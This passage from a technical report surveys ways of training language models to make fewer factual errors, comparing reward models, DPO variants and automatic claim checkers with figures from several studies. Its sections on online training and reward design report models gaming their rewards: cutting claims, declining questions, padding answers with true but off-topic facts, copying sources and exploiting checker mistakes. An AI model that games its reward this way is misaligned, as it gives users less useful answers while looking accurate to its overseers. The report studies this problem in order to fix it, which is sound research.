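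About 2,800 questions with marked answers went into fitting three reward models, one for each kind of fault. The factual one gives each sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one, and training multiplies this by a weight of 0.5:

factual reward = 0.5 × (sentences without errors − sentences with errors)

An answer with four supported sentences and one unsupported one earns 1.5. It would earn 2.0 without the unsupported sentence and 1.0 without one of the supported ones. An ordinary reward model gives one score for the whole answer, so it takes many examples to identify which sentence was at fault during training. On this reward alone, adding a sentence raises the expected reward whenever the sentence is more than 50% likely to be right. A test that takes away one point for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

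Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, a small model by current standards. Their factual reward model detected no error in 74.9% of sentences before training on feedback, 78.1% after training on preferences and 81.6% after training on marked errors. These figures are biased towards the last method, which used the same reward model in training, but human raters also found that it produced the fewest factual errors. When raters compared overall quality on 200 questions, they preferred its answers 61 times, preferred the preference-trained model's 49 times and judged 90 pairs as ties. The difference between 61 and 49 could be due to chance.

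Training on ordinary preferences also reduced factual errors in Wu and colleagues' study, whereas InstructGPT made up more information after preference training than after training on example answers alone. Part of the reason may be that Wu and colleagues gave raters the passages and told them to base their preferences on all the errors they could find.

The other two rewards were not enough to keep the model accurate. When the researchers removed the factual reward, the share of sentences without detected errors fell to 64.0%, compared with 73.5% on the same questions before training. The model answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. When they removed the relevance reward instead, the model copied from the passages and its answers grew 76% longer.

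The factual reward model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. It often misclassified sentences that paraphrased the passage, which could push a model towards copying. The ordinary reward model was less accurate at its own task, predicting only 57.2% of raters' preferences.

### Letting a model find the errors

If a language model can find the errors, the developer no longer has to pay for those six minutes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, had GPT-4 list the false statements in answers from two small models, Alpaca and Vicuna. GPT-4 then rewrote each faulty answer until it found nothing wrong, up to a limit of five rewrites. The researchers paired each original answer with its corrected version, trained a reward model on these preference pairs, and then trained the language model itself. They call the method RLHF, but this report classes it as AI feedback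 because GPT-4 supplied the judgements.

The table gives the share of answers that contained at least one false statement.

| Subject | Alpaca before | Alpaca after | Vicuna before | Vicuna after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 75.6% | 67.0% | 72.6% | 70.9% |
| Finance | 73.4% | 70.1% | 73.1% | 70.3% |
| Science | 48.0% | 47.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| Education | 78.8% | 64.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |
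| General knowledge | 65.3% | 55.3% | 64.5% | 53.8% |

With about 200 test questions per subject, a change of less than roughly ten points could be chance. By that standard, both models clearly improved in general knowledge and Alpaca also did in education, but neither improved measurably in science. The answers also became more concise, which alone would lower these figures. The share of false statements fell less, from 29.0% to 25.0% for Alpaca on general knowledge.

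GPT-4 judged the statements from memory, so it could correct only errors it recognised. Its verdicts on ChatGPT's science answers matched those of human labellers 92.7% of the time. But GPT-4 counted only about 6% of ChatGPT's science statements as false, so a checker that called every statement true would probably have matched the labellers about as often.

Looking things up takes more steps. Most methods automate claim-level checking in roughly this sequence:

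1. The model in training writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A language model splits each answer into single claims.
3. A search finds passages that bear on each claim.
4. A checking model decides whether the passages support the claim, which gives each answer a precision score.
5. The developer turns the scores into preference pairs for DPO, or uses them directly as rewards.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used this sequence to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models, checking claims against Wikipedia with the FActScore method. They generated ten short biographies for each of 296 well-known people. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the set yields up to 13,320 pairs once ties are excluded. In each pair, the preferred biography is the one with the higher score. They did the same with questions about 150 medical conditions.

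They also tried a version that needs no reference text. It turns a claim such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris" into a question, asks a model that question 20 times, and uses the share of the most common answer as the score. If 14 of the 20 answers are "Paris", the claim scores 0.7. This works to the extent that models answer less consistently on facts they haven't learned, but a model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it consistently, and the myth will score well.

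| Version of Llama 2 | Biographies: correct and wrong claims | Share correct | Medical answers: correct and wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat version, trained on human preferences | 19.0 and 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 and 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Example answers only | 12.2 and 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 and 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Then pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 and 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 and 3.5 | 78.3% |
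| Then pairs scored by consistency | 11.3 and 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 and 4.8 | 70.4% |

Comparing the chat version with the other models is not quite fair, because Meta trained it for every kind of request, while the others were trained on biographies and medical questions. Training the chat version itself on factual pairs is a better test of what those pairs add. This raised its accuracy from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical answers, so factual pairs still improved accuracy after training on human preferences, though by less than the table suggests.

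Tian and colleagues also paid people to check the results for the older Llama 1. These checkers found that accuracy on biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, about the same gain as under the automatic score. On medical answers, they found a gain of 17.6 percentage points, compared with 27.2 under the automatic score. The improvement was real in both cases, but the automatic score overstated the medical gain by about half.

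### Accurate answers that teach the wrong lesson

Training a model on the most accurate answers available, whoever wrote them, can make it less accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues found this in *FLAME* (2024). They started with a version of Llama 2 whose biographies scored 39.1% on FActScore, or 55.4% when it could consult retrieved documents. They used DPO to train the model to prefer the document-assisted biographies to its own unassisted ones. Its score fell to 23.5%, and false claims per biography rose from 22.0 to 34.9.

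The preferred biographies were usually the more accurate ones, so bad labels probably weren't the problem. Lin and colleagues think the problem was that those biographies contained facts the model didn't know. The model can't learn all those facts from a few hundred examples, but it can easily learn to write in the same detail, and then it has to make the details up. When the model itself wrote both biographies in a pair and FActScore chose between them, the score rose to 41.6%. This is some of the better evidence for on-policy data. It also raises a doubt about training on answers that experts wrote or corrected, which may contain many facts the model doesn't know.

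FLAME applies the lesson to general training. A model first classifies each request as factual ("a brief history of coffee") or not (a story about a pig who goes to the moon). For factual requests, the example answers come from the original model instead of people, and the DPO stage gets extra pairs chosen for accuracy. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this raised the FActScore of biographies by 5.6 points over the ordinary procedure, while general helpfulness stayed about the same (a 51.2% win rate). Both procedures used the model's own judgements for their ordinary preferences, so the result shows an improvement over AI feedback, not over feedback from human raters.

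### Overruling a preference for a false answer

A developer who already has preference data may not want to start again. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, keep the old pairs and add one label per answer: h is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. For each pair they compute

Δh = h(rejected answer) − h(preferred answer)

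If Δh is negative, the preferred answer is the false one, and the method swaps the two. Otherwise, it keeps the original preference.

They give the example of a question about the capital of Australia. One answer confidently gives Sydney, the country's largest and most iconic city, and the other gives "Canberra". If a rater prefers the first, h is 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the rejected one, so Δh is −1. The method then swaps them, which makes "Canberra" the preferred answer and changes Δh to +1.

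The method also trains harder on pairs like this. Ordinary DPO minimises −ln sigmoid(βm), where m measures how far training has already shifted the odds towards the preferred answer (it is the logarithm of that shift). The new version minimises

−ln sigmoid(β(m − λΔh))

where λ (lambda) sets the size of the extra demand. At the start m is 0. With β = 0.1, ordinary DPO pushes on the pair at half of its maximum strength. Once m reaches 30, which is possible for long answers because m adds up changes over every token, the push has faded to about 5% of the maximum. With λ = 100, the value used for the main results, the push begins at almost full strength and is still there at m = 30. The model therefore keeps learning from the Sydney pair long after ordinary DPO would have treated it as settled.

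When both answers are false, Δh is 0 and nothing changes, so the model still learns from the pair to prefer whichever answer the rater liked. Leaving out such pairs increased hallucinations in three of five models and reduced them in the other two.

Chaduvula and colleagues began with a public collection of about 80,000 preferences from people and models. GPT-4o-mini added the factual labels, and a model created more pairs by inserting errors into correct answers. GPT-4o-mini also judged which answers had noticeable factual errors, and the table shows their share.

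| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Factuality-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased the error rate in five of the seven models. The new version did better than ordinary DPO on every model, though Gemma-2-2B still made more errors than before training. For Qwen2.5-14B, label swapping alone cut errors from 8.0% to 3.6%, and the extra push alone cut them to 3.2%.

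GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the trained models could have learned to avoid only the errors it detects. On a sample, though, its scores correlated well with people's (0.8). On 500 TruthfulQA questions, which were scored without GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B picked the right option 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after the new version. The drop after ordinary DPO could be due to chance, but the gain after the new version probably isn't.

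### Why models learn to say less

The methods described so far use training pairs that are fixed in advance. In online training, the model generates new answers as it learns and an automatic check scores each one, so the feedback always applies to the model's current answers. This repeated scoring also gives the model many opportunities to learn what the check fails to detect.

Wang and colleagues deducted points for thin answers, but too few to stop their models from saying less. A long-form answer scored 1 point if all its claims checked out, and lost 0.2 if it was bare or 0.1 if it had only some extra detail. Suppose each claim is right 97% of the time, independently of the others. An answer with 20 claims is entirely right 54% of the time, and one with 10 claims 74% of the time. Even if the shorter answer loses 0.1 for lack of detail, it averages 0.64 points, compared with 0.54 for the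 longer one. In a test of faithfulness to a supplied text, the average number of claims per answer from one of their models, MiMo-7B, fell from 14.2 to 6.2.

Models also learned to decline to answer. For short questions, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model gains by guessing only if it is more than 10% likely to be right. After training, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of requests for biographies. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, one version of the training cut the model's wrong answers from 70.6% to 5.0%, but its right answers fell from 2.7% to 0.7%. Users are better off with a model that admits ignorance than with one that is usually wrong, but this model hadn't become more knowledgeable. Wang and colleagues noticed that models became more cautious early in training, when the error rate dropped quickly, while accuracy improved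 later and more slowly.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance together

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by researchers at Meta, uses a reward with a separate term for each way of cheating:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μR

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the evidence supports, so the first term is close to precision. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the one before. R is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.

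The researchers needed R because of answers like the one their model gave when they asked who Leon Wildes is. It said that he is an immigration attorney, that details of his work weren't readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

Three hypothetical answers to that question show how the weights matter. Suppose the judge prefers only the detailed, relevant one to the original model's answer.

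| Answer | Supported claims | Precision term only | λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and relevant | 5 of 5 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Detailed and relevant | 32 of 40 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| Detailed and off the subject | 40 of 45 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.24 |

When only precision counts, the irrelevant answer about immigration law scores higher than the useful one. A relevance bonus of 0.1 is enough to put the useful answer slightly ahead, but raising the weight on detail reverses the order again.

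Something similar happened in the experiments, where Llama-3.1-8B was trained with different versions of the reward. The figures are averages over six sets of prompts, and GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answers were better than the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
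| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In the second row of results after training, the model looks best on facts and worst on usefulness because it padded its answers with true but general statements. The researchers' main result comes from a version without the detail term. Their fuller reward is still a reasonable choice for someone who wants more information and will accept a few more errors, but no setting was best on every measure.

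The same researchers trained a model with DPO on pairs chosen for precision. It reached 67.8% precision, about the same as online training, but its win rate was only 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for the main model. Most of that gap could come from the relevance term, which the DPO pairs lacked. A closer comparison is online training on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%.

Nobody checked these results by hand, which the researchers attribute to the cost. They used different models for training and evaluation to reduce the risk that the trained model had only learned one checker's biases.

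### Checking against what the model already knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, search for evidence before training begins. Their method, developed at Baidu, has the original model answer each question eight times, then extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims become a checklist for that question. The method also uses both the supported and refuted claims to train a small model to estimate whether a claim is true without looking it up.

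During training, a new answer can agree with an item on the checklist, contradict it or leave it out. If an answer gets 12 of 20 items right, contradicts 2 and omits 6, its recall is 12/20, or 60%, and its precision on the checklist is 12/14, or 86%. The small model then scores every claim in the answer, including those that aren't on the checklist. The final reward is a weighted average of recall, precision and the small model's score, plus smaller terms for length, format and general quality.

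Changing the weights shows what each part does. The table is for Qwen2.5-14B, and it measures recall against a target of 32 supported claims.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truth estimate, equally weighted | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| Truth estimate only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |

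The truth estimate alone produced the most precise but least informative model, and adding the checklist kept the model from saying too little. The high win rates are partly due to a weak opponent, a model that had not been trained to answer questions. When the method started from the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model, it mainly got the model to state more of what it knew. Recall on LongFact rose from 41.2% to 68.6% (against a target of 64 claims), while precision rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%.

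This design avoids the problem that Lin and colleagues found, because the original model could already generate everything on the checklist. For the same reason, it can't teach the model anything new. An important fact that the model left out of all eight attempts will not appear on the checklist, even after a Wikipedia check, which can only remove false claims.

### How automatic checks compare with people

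A professional takes about nine minutes to check a biography, at a cost of about $4, which is impractical for the number of checks online training needs. The main run in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each. At those rates, checking all 16,000 answers by hand would take about 2,400 hours and cost about $64,000, and training would have to pause at every step until the checks were done.

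Automatic checks can be slow as well. The original version of VeriScore, a checker that uses Google Search, took about two minutes per answer. The Meta researchers reduced this to under five seconds by running many steps at once, which occupied 32 specialised chips. Li and colleagues at Baidu compared three kinds of check on 50 answers, running the steps in parallel:

| Check | Seconds | Searches | Tokens read | Tokens written |
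|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 10.6 | 52 | 56,678 | 5,926 |
| VeriScore | 10.9 | 33 | 334,078 | 3,407 |
| Checklist and truth estimate | 2.0 | 0 | 1,453 | 851 |

At assumed prices of $1 per million tokens read, $4 per million written and $1 per thousand searches, FActScore costs about 13 cents an answer, VeriScore about 38 cents and the Baidu method about half a cent. Checking the 16,000 answers with VeriScore, the most expensive of the three, would cost roughly $6,100, about a tenth of the $64,000 for human checks. The Baidu method also needs 20 hours of preparation, but a training step takes 127 seconds with it and 1,056 with FActScore, so it makes up that time after about 78 steps.

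The price advantage of machine checkers is clearer than their advantage in accuracy. In the work by Jain and colleagues, an AI system with web search judged single sentences more accurately than online workers did. But machines make their own kinds of mistake, and these matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation because the model can learn to exploit them. If a checker wrongly accepts one kind of false claim, every answer containing such a claim gets too high a reward, and the model will make more of them. Human raters can introduce systematic bias in the same way.

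Missing evidence creates a bias against true claims. A fact about a little-known person may be absent from Wikipedia, and if the checker counts it as unsupported, the model learns to leave such facts out. Tian and colleagues chose only people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages, so their results provide little evidence about subjects without a good reference. A doctor's judgement about one patient, or a lawyer's reading of an unsettled statute, often can't be checked against any reference.

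Checkers can also misjudge a model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues checked the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. This made the model more faithful to supplied texts but worsened its results on LongFact. They suspect that the checker counted guesses as false claims even when the model later corrected them, and so penalised it for reconsidering.

### Crediting a change to human feedback

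Released models have usually gone through several of these kinds of training, along with others unrelated to facts, so a change in a new model's error rate is weak evidence about the effect of any one kind. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* compares two models that reason at length before answering with related models that don't. The share of claims that were supported was 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% for QwQ-32B, compared with 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B.

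The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming caused the extra errors, because it rewards solving problems regardless of whether other statements are true. That is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effect of this training from that of other changes between the two models. GPT-4o still preferred the reasoning models' answers, choosing DeepSeek-R1's in 55.0% of comparisons and QwQ-32B's in 68.0%, so a developer who looked only at those preferences would have seen an improvement.

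Even a developer with complete records can't always tell how much each training signal improved accuracy, because the signals' effects overlap. Suppose a model makes factual errors in 20% of its answers with neither human preferences nor a factual reward, 15% with preferences alone, 12% with the factual reward alone and 11% with both. Preferences seem to remove five percentage points of error if the developer adds them first, but only one if the developer adds them after the factual reward. An outsider who sees only the fall from 20% to 11% can't tell how much either signal contributed, or whether the factual reward would have been enough without any raters.

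The test conditions may change too. A new model might have web search when the old one didn't, or decline more of the hard questions, as Qwen3-4B learned to do. To measure what human feedback added, a developer would have to train versions of the same model with and without it, keep everything else fixed, and report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Wu and colleagues and Chaduvula and colleagues made such comparisons by removing one part of the training at a time, but only on models with at most 14 billion parameters.
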